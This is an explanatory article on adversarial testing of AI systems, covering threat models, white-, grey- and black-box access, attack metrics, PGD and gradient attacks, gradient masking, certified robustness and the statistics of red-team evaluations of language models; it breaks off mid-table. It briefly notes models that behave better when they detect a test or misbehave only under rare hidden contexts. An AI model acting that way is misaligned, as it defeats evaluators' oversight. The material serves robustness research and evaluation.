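# Adversarial testing with inside access to a system, and how it differs from black-box attacks

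## What a tester can know about a system

Adversarial testing is the deliberate search for inputs that make an AI system fail. The tester builds each input to cause an error, whereas ordinary testing counts the errors a system makes on a sample of typical inputs. The field grew out of computer security. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces it back to work such as a 2004 study showing that altered inputs could fool the simple classifiers in spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently worked out how to calculate small changes to an input that make a neural network give the wrong answer.

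That calculation required a copy of the network. Someone attacking a commercial system over the internet usually has no copy and works with whatever else is available, such as the system's answers, a similar model, or a published description of its safeguards. Anything that helps build a test is a resource, and the system being tested is the target. A tester's resources determine which tests are possible, and nobody can interpret a result without knowing what those resources were.

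### Adversarial examples, threat models and two measures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen or altered so that the target gets it wrong. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) sets out a standard formal definition for images. Given a natural input x and a measure D of the distance between two inputs, an altered input x′ is an adversarial example if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the target misclassifies x′. The number ε is the perturbation budget. D is often the largest change to any single pixel, in which case ε caps how far each pixel may move. The budget must be small enough that the picture still shows the same thing, because if a cat is still plainly a cat and the label changes, the target has made a mistake.

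The distance between the original and altered input matters less outside images. The author of a malicious program can rewrite as much of it as they like, as long as it still does its damage. A jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets a language model to comply with a request it should refuse, need not resemble any earlier prompt. Its success depends on whether the response is harmful, which somebody has to judge.

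A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, can do and knows. The attacker may want to cause any error or one particular error (a malware author only cares about getting a malicious program labelled safe). Abilities include how much the attacker may change an input (the perturbation budget) and how many inputs the attacker may send to the target (the query budget). Carlini and colleagues consider the threat model part of the defence, because without it nobody can show that the defence has failed. If developers claim robustness to changes of up to 1.5 on one measure of distance, an attack that uses a different measure does not disprove the claim, though it may be well worth publishing.

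Two measures carry most of the results in this field. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attack makes the target fail. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs the target still gets right when an attacker may alter each one within the budget. The second has a worst case built into it, which shows in the formula that Carlini and colleagues give for the expected loss of a model f under attack:

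$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x'),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here y is the correct label and L measures the error. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the formula gives the share of inputs for which some permitted change produces a wrong answer, and robust accuracy is one minus that share. Testers usually can't check every permitted change to an image to find the maximum, so they use the worst change that an actual attack finds. A weak attack misses changes that would have worked, so the measured robust accuracy comes out too high.

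If a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack makes it mislabel 630 of those 900, the attack success rate is 70% and the measured robust accuracy is 27%.

Attack success rates are hard to compare across tests. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats each rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on the requests the testers used, the rule for judging success and the conditions of the attack, including what the attacker knew. Trying each prompt once also measures something different from trying it many times and keeping the best response. The paper likens some published comparisons to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. By the same reasoning, if attackers who had one system's weights and attackers who saw only another system's answers both succeeded 40%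 of the time, that would not show that the two systems are equally safe.

### The resources, one by one

The weights are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. A tester who has them can run the target privately, with no limit on queries, and can compute gradients. For an image, the gradients show which way to change each pixel to increase the target's error, and how fast the error grows, while a tester without the weights has to guess. Text is harder because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount, so gradient-based attacks on language models rely on approximations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that the same access also lets a tester inspect and alter the network's internal activity, or train it further to see whether harmful abilities resurface.

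A tester may know the target network's architecture, meaning the number, type and size of its layers. This isn't enough to compute the target's gradients, but it lets the tester build a surrogate, a stand-in model with the same architecture. The tester attacks the surrogate with full access and then tries the results on the target. This is called a transfer attack.

*Training data.* A surrogate imitates the target better if it learns from the same data. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", the security field's name for a kind of review), sorted 164 attacks on image classifiers partly by how much data the attacker had and how closely it overlapped with the target's. They found no attack that assumed plenty of data with little or no overlap. This gap is odd because that situation is probably the most common in practice, since attackers can easily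 collect many roughly similar images but can rarely get the private training set.

Developers often start from a pre-trained model, called the backbone, and train it further. If the backbone is public, an attacker has the weights of part of the target. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes the typical case, a system that joins an open vision encoder (the component that turns an image into numbers) to a proprietary language model. Using only the encoder, an attacker can craft an image that misleads it, and the language model receives the distorted result. A public model that isn't part of the target can also help. If its makers trained it on similar data, the attacker benefits from that data without seeing it.

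*The defence's design.* A target may have defences such as an input filter or random noise added at run time. Knowing how one works lets a tester build an adaptive attack, which is designed around that particular defence. Carlini and colleagues give gradient masking as the standard example, in which a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the weakness. An off-the-shelf gradient attack then fails, but a tester who knows about the masking can change the quantity the attack optimises or recover the gradient information by sending queries. A few pages of description may be enough to give a tester this knowledge.

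A tester may have access to a system's output scores. Many classifiers return a probability for every label, and a language model can return one for every possible next token (a word or word fragment). These scores let the tester learn from failed attempts. If a change to the prompt slightly lowers the probability of a refusal, the tester knows the change helped even though the model still refuses. With enough queries, a tester can estimate gradients from scores alone.

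More information does not always produce a better attack. Commercial services often return scores for only the few most likely labels, and among 164 attacks, Suya and colleagues found only one designed for that situation. They wrote a stronger one, but it mostly lost to an existing method that used only the predicted label, presumably because researchers had put far more work into label-only attacks.

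A tester who sees only a system's plain output, such as a label or a piece of text, can still search for inputs that cause errors. One method starts from an input the target already gets wrong and moves it step by step towards the image the tester wants misclassified, keeping only the steps that leave the answer wrong. The main constraint is the number of queries, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000. Some attackers can't query the target at all before they attack. For example, a malware author who can't run the victim's detector gets only one try, and has to prepare it using a surrogate model or general knowledge.

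### White, grey and black boxes

Researchers usually classify an attacker's knowledge as white-box, grey-box or black-box. In the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters (the settings of the training process), and the definition also includes adaptive attacks. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system but may be able to query it. Grey-box attackers fall in between. For example, they may know the architecture but not the weights, know the weights but not the training data, or have data with the same distribution as the training set.

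Read literally, the NIST definitions make an attack on a downloadable language model grey-box whenever the model's developer has kept the training data private. Few papers apply the terms so strictly, and most researchers would call the attack white-box. It also fits the white-box setting in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which consists of access to the architecture, parameters, internal states and gradients.

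"Black-box" is the looser word of the two. Nasr and colleagues, who fully or substantially broke all 12 of the language-model defences they tried, distinguish three settings:

1. White-box, with full access to the model.
2. Black-box with logits, where each query returns the model's scores for every possible token or label.
3. Black-box, generation only, where each query returns the final text or label and nothing else.

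An attacker who sees scores can use them to make steady progress towards a jailbreak, while one who sees only responses may get the same refusal a hundred times. Both count as black-box. The NIST taxonomy likewise classifies score-based attacks as black-box evasion, but Casper and colleagues and *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) class access to sampling probabilities as grey-box. Surrogate models make the term even less precise. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreaks, lets black-box attackers use them, so such an attacker may be running gradient attacks on another model.

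A claim that a system "withstands black-box attacks" does not specify which attacks the testers tried. The terms are more useful if white-box means full knowledge of the target, including its weights and any defence, grey-box means access to scores or knowledge of the backbone, and black-box means the tester can only send inputs and see outputs. Even with these definitions, each label only summarises the resources a tester has.

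### Finer descriptions of partial knowledge

The grey range is wide, and Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report*, proposed the FAIL framework to divide it up. The letters stand for four dimensions:

- Features: which of the properties that the target reads does the attacker know? A malware detector may combine public ones, such as a program's system calls, with undisclosed ones, such as a reputation score.
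- Algorithm: does the attacker know the type of model, how its developers trained it, and its parameters?
- Instances: how much of the training set does the attacker have, and is it enough to train a good surrogate?
- Leverage: which features can the attacker change?

Leverage is an attacker's ability to manipulate a system's inputs, and an attacker may know about inputs they can't manipulate. One of the systems in the study predicts which software flaws criminals will exploit, using Twitter posts and public databases of flaws. An attacker can read both sources but can only influence the system by writing tweets.

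Suciu and colleagues tested how each gap in an attacker's knowledge affects an attack. They ran an established attack on a small network that reads handwritten digits, with 100 attempts per setting. With full knowledge, the attack succeeded 80% of the time. When they cropped the attacker's images to hide 32% of the pixels, it succeeded on 67% of attempts against the attacker's own surrogate and 3% against the target. (With 62% hidden, the figure for the target was 7%, a difference too small to mean much on 100 attempts.) When the surrogate had one hidden layer too few, the attack succeeded on 99% of attempts against the surrogate and 10% against the target. When the attacker had 70% of the training data, the rates were 93% and 18%. This was one old attack on one small network, and the exact figures will not carry over to today's systems. But the results show that an attacker with partial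 knowledge who checks only against a surrogate can be badly wrong about how well the attack will work on the target.

FAIL describes the model and its inputs. Casper and colleagues add information about how the developer built and deployed the system, which they call outside-the-box access. It includes source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the findings of the developer's own evaluations. Much of it helps a tester decide where to look. Internal findings let outside testers focus on what the developer has not covered, and knowing that an unrepresentative group supplied the training feedback suggests particular biases to test for. Code and hyperparameters save time, since working out settings for further training can take weeks or months. Casper and colleagues list this access separately from white-box access because a tester can have either one without the other.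 For example, a tester might have all of a model's weights but not know what data the developer trained it on.

### Why testers assume the design is public

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, was that a system must not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. Only the key, which is short and easy to change, has to stay secret. Equipment gets captured and people talk, and replacing a whole cipher system in the field is far harder than issuing new keys.

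Carlini and colleagues apply this to machine learning and advise developers to assume that an attacker knows how the defence works, even when the attacker cannot see the model. They allow some secrets, provided the defender can replace them easily and an attacker cannot extract them through queries. Fresh random noise for each input meets both conditions. A single fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. The weights of a large model do poorly on the first condition, since replacing them means retraining the model.

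Testers also have a second, more practical reason to give an attacker full knowledge, which is that it permits the strongest attacks. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that this gives the most accurate measurement of how robust a defence is. Nasr and colleagues also assume that the attacker has a lot of computing power. If a cluster of graphics processors can beat a defence in 24 hours, they do not consider the defence secure just because the attack needs that much computation.

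Suciu and colleagues object that most security-critical systems use proprietary models, so tests that give the attacker full knowledge of the system overstate the real danger. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) takes a middle position, arguing that a compelling threat model should grant at least the architecture, the training algorithm and query access, but may keep the weights secret. The objection is fair if the question is how dangerous today's attackers are, but it is a weaker guide to design because protection that relies on secrecy ends once the secret gets out.

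### The tester's knowledge and the attacker's

A tester's access to a system often differs from the access the threat model grants an attacker, and some tests involve no attacker at all. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, so a tester may use gradients to search for it directly. A tester might do this with a car's vision system, even though nobody is trying to crash the car.

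A tester often knows more about a system than an attacker will. A developer can use a model's weights to attack it even if the public will only reach it through a chat window, and Casper and colleagues argue that such tests still find more problems than black-box tests do. The more worrying case is an attacker who knows more than the tester. Outside auditors of proprietary models have mostly been limited to queries, but attackers may later get the weights, as happened when the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked. A reassuring audit based only on queries would then have tested the model against a weaker attacker than the real one.

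A tester with full access can imitate a weaker attacker by not using some of the available resources, as Suciu and colleagues did when they cropped the images. A tester with only query access cannot imitate an attacker who has the weights this way.

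## What a successful or a failed attack proves

A classifier with four weights is small enough to attack by hand with each kind of access in turn. Its weakness stays the same, but the estimate of that weakness depends on the tester's resources.

### One classifier, attacked by hand

The target multiplies each of four numbers by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Its weights are w = (2, −1, 0.5, −0.5), and it labels an input positive if the score is above 0. The input x = (0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2) scores 0.8 − 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.7, so its label is positive. Suppose this label is correct. The tester wants a negative label and may change each number by at most ε.

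A tester who knows the weights lowers the numbers whose weights are positive and raises the others, each by the full ε. The score then falls by ε × (2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 4ε, and no permitted change lowers it further. The label flips once 4ε reaches 0.7, at ε = 0.175. At ε = 0.2 the altered input is (0.2, 0.3, 0, 0.4), which scores −0.1. The tester finds this attack without sending any queries and also knows that every attack with ε below 0.175 must fail.

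A tester who knows nothing about the system and moves each number up or down by 0.2 at random has a 1 in 16 chance of success, because only one of the 16 combinations of directions works. Even the mildest mistake, raising the third number instead of lowering it, leaves the score at 0.1. A tester who picks each change at random from the whole range between −0.2 and 0.2 succeeds about once in 3,072 tries.

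If the target returns its score, the tester can find the weights with five queries. The tester sends x, then four copies of x, each with a different number raised by 0.1. The scores are 0.7, 0.9, 0.6, 0.75 and 0.65. Subtracting 0.7 from each of the last four and dividing by 0.1 gives the weights: 2, −1, 0.5 and −0.5. Five queries are enough because the target is linear. In a neural network, the effect of a small change differs from one input to the next, so the tester has to keep measuring.

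If the target returns only a label, the 15 wrong combinations all produce the same answer, so a failed try gives no hint about which one to try next. A tester who tries them in random order, without repeats, needs 8.5 tries on average. An input with 20 numbers would have about a million combinations, and if only one worked, the average would be about half a million tries.

Finally, a tester might build a surrogate with the weights (1.8, −1.2, −0.2, −0.6), in which the third sign is wrong. At ε = 0.2, the best attack on the surrogate succeeds, lowering its score from 0.44 to −0.32. The same input still scores 0.1 on the target, so the attack fails there. Because of the wrong sign, the attack lowers the target's score by only 3ε, so it needs ε to reach 0.233. A tester who built attacks only from the surrogate would overstate the safe radius by a third.

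### What a success settles

A successful attack proves that a failure exists. Anyone can send (0.2, 0.3, 0, 0.4) to the target and see the wrong label. The tester calculated this input from the weights, but it works equally well for an attacker who has never seen them. A successful attack doesn't show how easily a less informed attacker would find the same input.

A successful attack on a language model is slightly weaker proof, because the judgement that a response was harmful may be wrong. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if a test procedure raises a false alarm 1% of the time, a failure that the testers can reproduce multiplies the odds that the model is capable of it by about 100. Clean results can't provide similarly strong evidence that a model never misbehaves, because a model that misbehaves extremely rarely produces them almost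 as often as one that never does.

A successful attack reveals much less about how often the target fails, and can even be evidence that the failure rate is low. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model gives harmful answers to 1% or 0.5% of a class of prompts. In 520 prompts, the first rate would produce about five harmful answers and the second between two and three. By Kaur's formula, seeing exactly one harmful answer favours the lower rate by nearly seven to one.

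### What a failed search settles

When an attack fails, either the model is robust or the attack was too weak to find an adversarial example that exists. The surrogate attack at ε = 0.2 failed because it was too weak. Both cases look the same to the tester, so Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues proposed planting an adversarial example in the model and checking whether the attack finds it (*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, 2022).

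The testers keep every layer of the target except the last and train a new last layer for each test image. The new layer has to separate slightly altered copies of the image from copies altered as much as the budget allows. Once it does this perfectly, the modified network gives some inputs within the budget a different label from the original image, so adversarial examples certainly exist. The testers then rerun the original attack on the modified network. They also run a purely random search to check that these examples aren't too easy to find.

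Zimmermann and colleagues applied this test to 13 defences from peer-reviewed papers, and the original evaluations of 11 failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two with stronger attacks. An evaluation that fails the test gives no reason to think the defence is strong, but the failure does not prove that the defence is weak.

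Some defences include a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. An attack can pass the ordinary test while ignoring the detector, so for these defences the group added an inverted test, in which the attack must find an input that the detector flags. An adequate attack must pass both tests.

Other checks take less work. Carlini and colleagues point out that a larger perturbation budget should never lower the attack success rate, and that an attack with no budget limit should always succeed eventually. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same plain grey. If a classifier still appears to beat random guessing at that budget, that suggests the attack is faulty.

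### Attacks bound robust accuracy from above

Weak attacks miss changes that would have worked, so the robust accuracy a tester measures is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, a better attack could lower the 27% but not raise it.

Testers can tighten the bound by combining attacks image by image, counting an image as robust only if it survives all of them:

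$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\,\min_{a\in A}\; c\big(a(x_i)\big)$$

Here A is the set of attacks tried, a(x) is the altered input that attack a produces, and c is 1 if the target labels it correctly and 0 if not. Two attacks that each leave 60% of images correctly labeled could together leave as few as 20%, if they succeed on different images. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting results this way because separate averages for each attack don't show how many images both attacks fool.

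A tester who has the weights can also send queries, so more access never weakens the best available attack, but the attack the tester actually runs may still do worse than a query-only one. If a cruder method that only sends queries finds more failures than a gradient attack, Carlini and colleagues treat this as strong evidence of gradient masking. They advise testers to look at the inputs on which only the query method succeeded and work out why the gradient attack missed them.

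With language models, testers usually measure harmful behaviour instead of accuracy, which reverses the direction of the bound. The worst behaviour they find is a lower bound on the worst the model can do, as Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. Testers can't find the true worst case by trying every prompt, because there are far more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe.

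### Counting failed tries

Failed tries support one numerical claim if they are independent and all come from the same procedure. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance that n tries all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the rule of three, p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After 300 independent failures, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the procedure succeeds less than about 1% of the time.

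The rule is familiar in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) restated it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, for surgeons reporting series of operations without complications. They credit the formula to Hanley and recommend it for series of more than 30 patients.

Kaur applies the same arithmetic to tests of language models. The largest of the eight test suites in that study had 2,100 prompts, and AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520. The table gives the chance that a model with a given rate of harmful answers produces none during a test.

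| True rate of harmful answers | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 12% | about 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 81% | 37% |

If a few hundred prompts produce no failures, that is decent evidence against common failures but almost none against rare ones. Getting the chance of seeing no failures below 5% takes 299 prompts if the system fails on 1 in 100, and 29,956 if it fails on 1 in 10,000.

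The bound also applies only to the kind of attack the tester used. At ε = 0.2, a tester who tries 300 random changes to the four numbers will find no failure about 91% of the time. The tester may then correctly report that fewer than 1% of such changes cause a failure. The true share is about 0.03%, and someone with the weights can find one of those changes directly.

Test suites often contain many prompts written from one template, and these prompts are not independent, since a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the rest. Kaur adjusts for this with a standard correction from survey statistics. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, each prompt counts as about 0.29 of an independent one, so 520 prompts count as roughly 150 and the upper limit rises from 0.6% to about 2%.

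It is sometimes unclear what counts as one attempt. Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model gave four failures among 328 prompts, with five responses sampled for each. That puts the failure rate per prompt somewhere between 0.33% and 3.09%. The failure rate per response matters too, because responses are what users receive, but the report did not give the number of bad ones among the 1,640.

An expert who sends 100 prompts, choosing each based on the last answer, has run one trial, not 100. Kaur thinks testers are most likely to misuse these formulas in their own favour by counting such prompts separately. A single campaign can still be strong evidence if it is much more likely to succeed against an unsafe model than an acceptable one. Suppose a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable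 by nine. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 harmless answers to shift the odds as much, if the tester were deciding between harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. If the campaign would succeed against 90% of both groups, its failure would not change the odds.

To find the first of those percentages, testers have to run the campaign on a model they know to be unsafe, as with planted failures. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the results. This control can also mislead, because a model that behaves better when it detects a test will make the campaign look more informative than it is.

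Better questioning does not help with some targets. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers a model whose behaviour depends on a hidden context that tests rarely trigger. If the number of tests multiplied by the probability of that context is around one or less, no method based only on the answers can reliably estimate the risk, even if the tester adapts each query to earlier results. The paper also proves that examining the model's internal state avoids this limit. Presumably, this works only if the hidden context leaves a readable trace inside the model.

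### Certificates bound it from below

A certificate is a proof that no change to a given input within the budget alters the target's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the target answers correctly and that have a certificate. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy for those inputs and that budget. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) contrasts it with measured robust accuracy, which covers only the attacks that the testers ran. True robust accuracy lies between the two.

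The four-weight classifier is easy to certify. At ε = 0.1 the first number lies between 0.3 and 0.5, so it contributes at least 0.6 to the score. The other three contribute at least −0.2, 0.05 and −0.15. The score therefore can't fall below 0.3, and the label can't change. The same calculation works up to ε = 0.175, which is also where the attack starts to succeed.

Interval bound propagation does the same thing for a neural network, one layer at a time, but it computes each layer's ranges without accounting for how the values depend on one another. Suppose two units copy the first number and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the ranges allow anything between −2ε and 2ε. This excess width grows over many layers, so the method may fail to certify a safe input.

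Exact methods always give a definite answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, reported that nobody had made them work on networks with more than about 100,000 activations, the values that a network's units output. Both exact methods and interval propagation need all the weights.

Developers can train a network so that a usually loose bound on its error becomes tight enough to be useful. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) did this for networks with one hidden layer, training them against an upper bound on the worst-case error. The usual alternative, adversarial training, uses the worst examples an attack finds, so the network can drift towards parameters where the attack is weak and the error only looks low. Training against an upper bound pushes the network away from parameters where the bound is loose.

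Randomized smoothing needs no weights. It builds a new classifier out of an existing one by adding random Gaussian noise (the bell-curve kind) to the input many times and returning the most frequent label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the top label comes up with probability at least p, where p is more than half, the new classifier's answer cannot change within the radius

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

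where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The radius is the straight-line distance between two inputs, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The proof makes no assumptions about the original network, which can be of any size.

With σ = 0.25, the four-weight classifier labels 88.4% of the noisy copies of x positive, which gives R = 0.298. This is the straight-line distance from x to the nearest input with a different label, and Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing always recovers this distance for a linear classifier. In terms of the earlier budget, changing each of the four numbers by ε moves the input by 2ε, so the label is safe up to ε = 0.149 (slightly less after allowing for sampling error). A tester who saw only labels would have a lower limit of 0.149 from smoothing and an upper limit of 0.233 from the surrogate, while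 the true value is 0.175.

Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image for 99.9% confidence, which took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the certified radius can't exceed about 4σ, for the same reason that 300 clean tries can't prove a rate of zero. For a radius of 0.5, which is enough to shift a single pixel value by half its range, their best classifier had a certified accuracy of 49% and an ordinary accuracy of 67%. For a radius of 3, the figures were 12% and 44%, since more noise allows a larger radius but makes pictures harder to recognise.

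An outsider cannot certify somebody else's neural network by smoothing it, even though smoothing needs only the network's answers. The certificate covers the smoothed classifier, which is a different system from the original, so the guarantee applies only if the developer deploys the smoothed version.

A certificate also doesn't show that a classifier's answer is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, emphasise that it guarantees only that changes to the input up to a certain size won't change the answer. For example, the adversarial input (0.2, 0.3, 0, 0.4) has a certificate because its negative label can't change while ε is below 0.025. A classifier that gave every input the same label would have a certificate for every input. Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can see certificates learns where adversarial examples cannot be and can search elsewhere. They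 would therefore show certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

Another limit, which Carlini and colleagues note, is that the proofs cover only a specific set of test inputs, not the inputs users will send later. A certificate against small pixel changes is also unlikely to cover a slight rotation of the image. Jailbreaks are not limited by a perturbation budget, so it is hard even to say what region a certificate should cover.

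## Attacks that use the model's weights and gradients

A tester who saw only the four-weight classifier's score needed five queries to work out how the score responds to each of the four input numbers. By the same method, one picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, would take 3,073 queries, because each picture consists of 3,072 numbers. A tester who has the weights gets the same information from one forward and one backward pass through the network.

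An attacker keeps the model's weights fixed and uses the backward pass to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the error. Training uses a closely related calculation to find how to change each weight to reduce the error on a fixed image.

### One step and many steps

Suppose the four-weight classifier converts its score into a probability p that the label is positive, using the standard logistic function, and that the loss is −log p. The score of 0.7 gives p = 0.668, and the gradient with respect to the input is −(1 − p)w, or about (−0.66, 0.33, −0.17, 0.17). An attacker can therefore raise the loss by lowering the first and third input numbers and raising the other two.

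The fast gradient sign method, which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced, moves every number by the whole budget in the direction that the gradient indicates:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big)$$

The formula uses only the sign of the gradient because the budget caps the change to each pixel separately, so even a pixel with a small gradient should be changed by the full ε. At ε = 0.2 it gives (0.2, 0.3, 0, 0.4), the same input that the tester found by hand.

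The 2014 paper argues that neural networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the method to work. Each pixel changes too little for anyone to notice, but thousands of these changes add up because they all push the score in the same direction. In one test, a network misclassified 89.4% of the altered inputs, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

In a network, however, the gradient changes as the picture changes, so the direction that looks best at the start may be wrong halfway there. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

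$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}),y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size and Π moves the result back inside the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. With pixel values from 0 to 255, a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, the loop runs as follows:

1. Start from a random picture within the budget. A pixel whose original value is 100 starts somewhere between 92 and 108.
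2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture.
3. Move each pixel by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Put back any pixel that has gone too far. If the pixel moves from 107 to 109, it returns to 108.
5. Repeat from step 2, for 20 steps in the group's hardest test on CIFAR-10, then start again from another random picture if there is time.

The loop is not guaranteed to end at the worst permitted picture. To see how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starts on each of several pictures. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, but accepted that much worse pictures might exist that such attacks would not find.

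Attackers can also change the quantity they maximise. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed an objective in 2017 that compares the network's raw scores. If z<sub>i</sub> is the score for label i and y is the correct label, the objective is

$$\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y$$

which is positive exactly when the network gets the picture wrong. Their original attack looked for the smallest change that flips the label, instead of the worst change within a fixed budget. Testers now often use the objective inside PGD.

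Mądry and colleagues also used PGD for adversarial training, attacking each batch of training pictures and training the network on the altered versions. Their CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of ordinary pictures correctly. The table gives its accuracy on altered pictures, according to which network's gradients the attacker used.

| Attack | The target's own gradients | A separately trained copy | A copy trained only on ordinary pictures |
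|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 56.1% | 67.0% | 85.6% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% | 64.2% | 86.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% | | |
| Carlini-Wagner objective, 30 steps | 46.8% | 78.7% | |

The network was 18 percentage points more accurate under the best transfer attack than under the best white-box attack. Mądry and colleagues classed the transfer attacks as black-box, although the attacker's copy had the same architecture and training method as the target, which requires considerable knowledge of the target. Attacks made with a copy that lacked adversarial training had almost no effect.

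### When the gradient misleads

In that table, attackers who knew more about the system had stronger attacks, as expected. Many other defences were easier to break with less knowledge, because the gradient was useless to the attacker or pointed in the wrong direction.

Suppose the developer of the four-weight classifier rounds every input to the nearest 0.1 before scoring it. Moving the first number from 0.40 to 0.41 no longer changes the score, so the gradient is zero and both attacks above stay where they started. A tester who stopped there would wrongly report that the classifier is robust. But (0.2, 0.3, 0, 0.4) passes through the rounding unchanged and still scores −0.1, so an attacker with access only to the old classifier could find this input there and fool the new one on the first try.

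This is gradient masking. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) lists several forms, in which the gradient is too small, too noisy or in the wrong direction. It also found that masking affects more than attacks, because step functions much like the rounding above made CLEVER overestimate how large a change is needed to fool a network.

Gradient masking can arise by accident. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) examined a version of the image classifier Inception v3 that Kurakin and others had earlier trained on pictures altered by a one-step attack. The training had made the network's loss curve so sharply around each picture that a single gradient step no longer produced a harmful change, but it had not made the network robust. With a budget of 16 out of 256, the one-step attack raised the trained network's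 error rate from 22.0% to only 26.6%, compared with 69.6% for the ordinary network. The trained network's error rate was 36.3% when the researchers computed the same attack on a different, undefended network and transferred it, and 64.8% when they moved the picture a small random distance before taking the gradient step.

Two full gradient steps reached only 58.3%, so a random first step worked better than a gradient step. The gradient was larger on average than in the ordinary network (0.17 against 0.10), but it poorly predicted the loss further away.

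The remedy was to train on altered pictures from several other, fixed networks as well. The network in training cannot make those attacks weaker, so it has to learn to resist them. For Inception v3, the worst error rate under transferred attacks, which need no access to the network's weights, fell from 40.8% to 33.4%, while the error rate on ordinary pictures rose from 22.0% to 24.2%. The new networks did no better than the old one against multi-step or randomised white-box attacks.

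A version of the defence came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition in which attackers could not query the defences. Another team won the competition with a defence that averaged 95.3% accuracy over all the submitted attacks but fell to 11.8% on some of them.

### Nine defences from one conference

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined all nine defences at the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference that claimed white-box security without a proof, and report that seven relied on gradient masking. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially, within the budget set in each original paper.

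They sorted the causes into three groups and found a way round each. Some defences "shatter" the gradient by including an operation such as rounding, which has no useful slope. Against these, the attacker runs the real defence forwards but substitutes a smooth approximation on the backward pass. For rounding, treating the output as equal to the input recovers the original weights. Using the approximation in both directions worked far less well or not at all, because the attack then optimises against the approximation instead of the real defence.

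Other defences add randomness, so each gradient reflects only one random draw. Averaging the gradient over several draws solves this, and ten were enough in one case. The remaining defences run a long loop of computation before classifying, and the gradient vanishes or explodes when it is computed back through the loop. The attacker either uses the same approximation method or rewrites the problem in variables for which the loop makes no difference.

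| Defence | Effect on gradients | Accuracy left |
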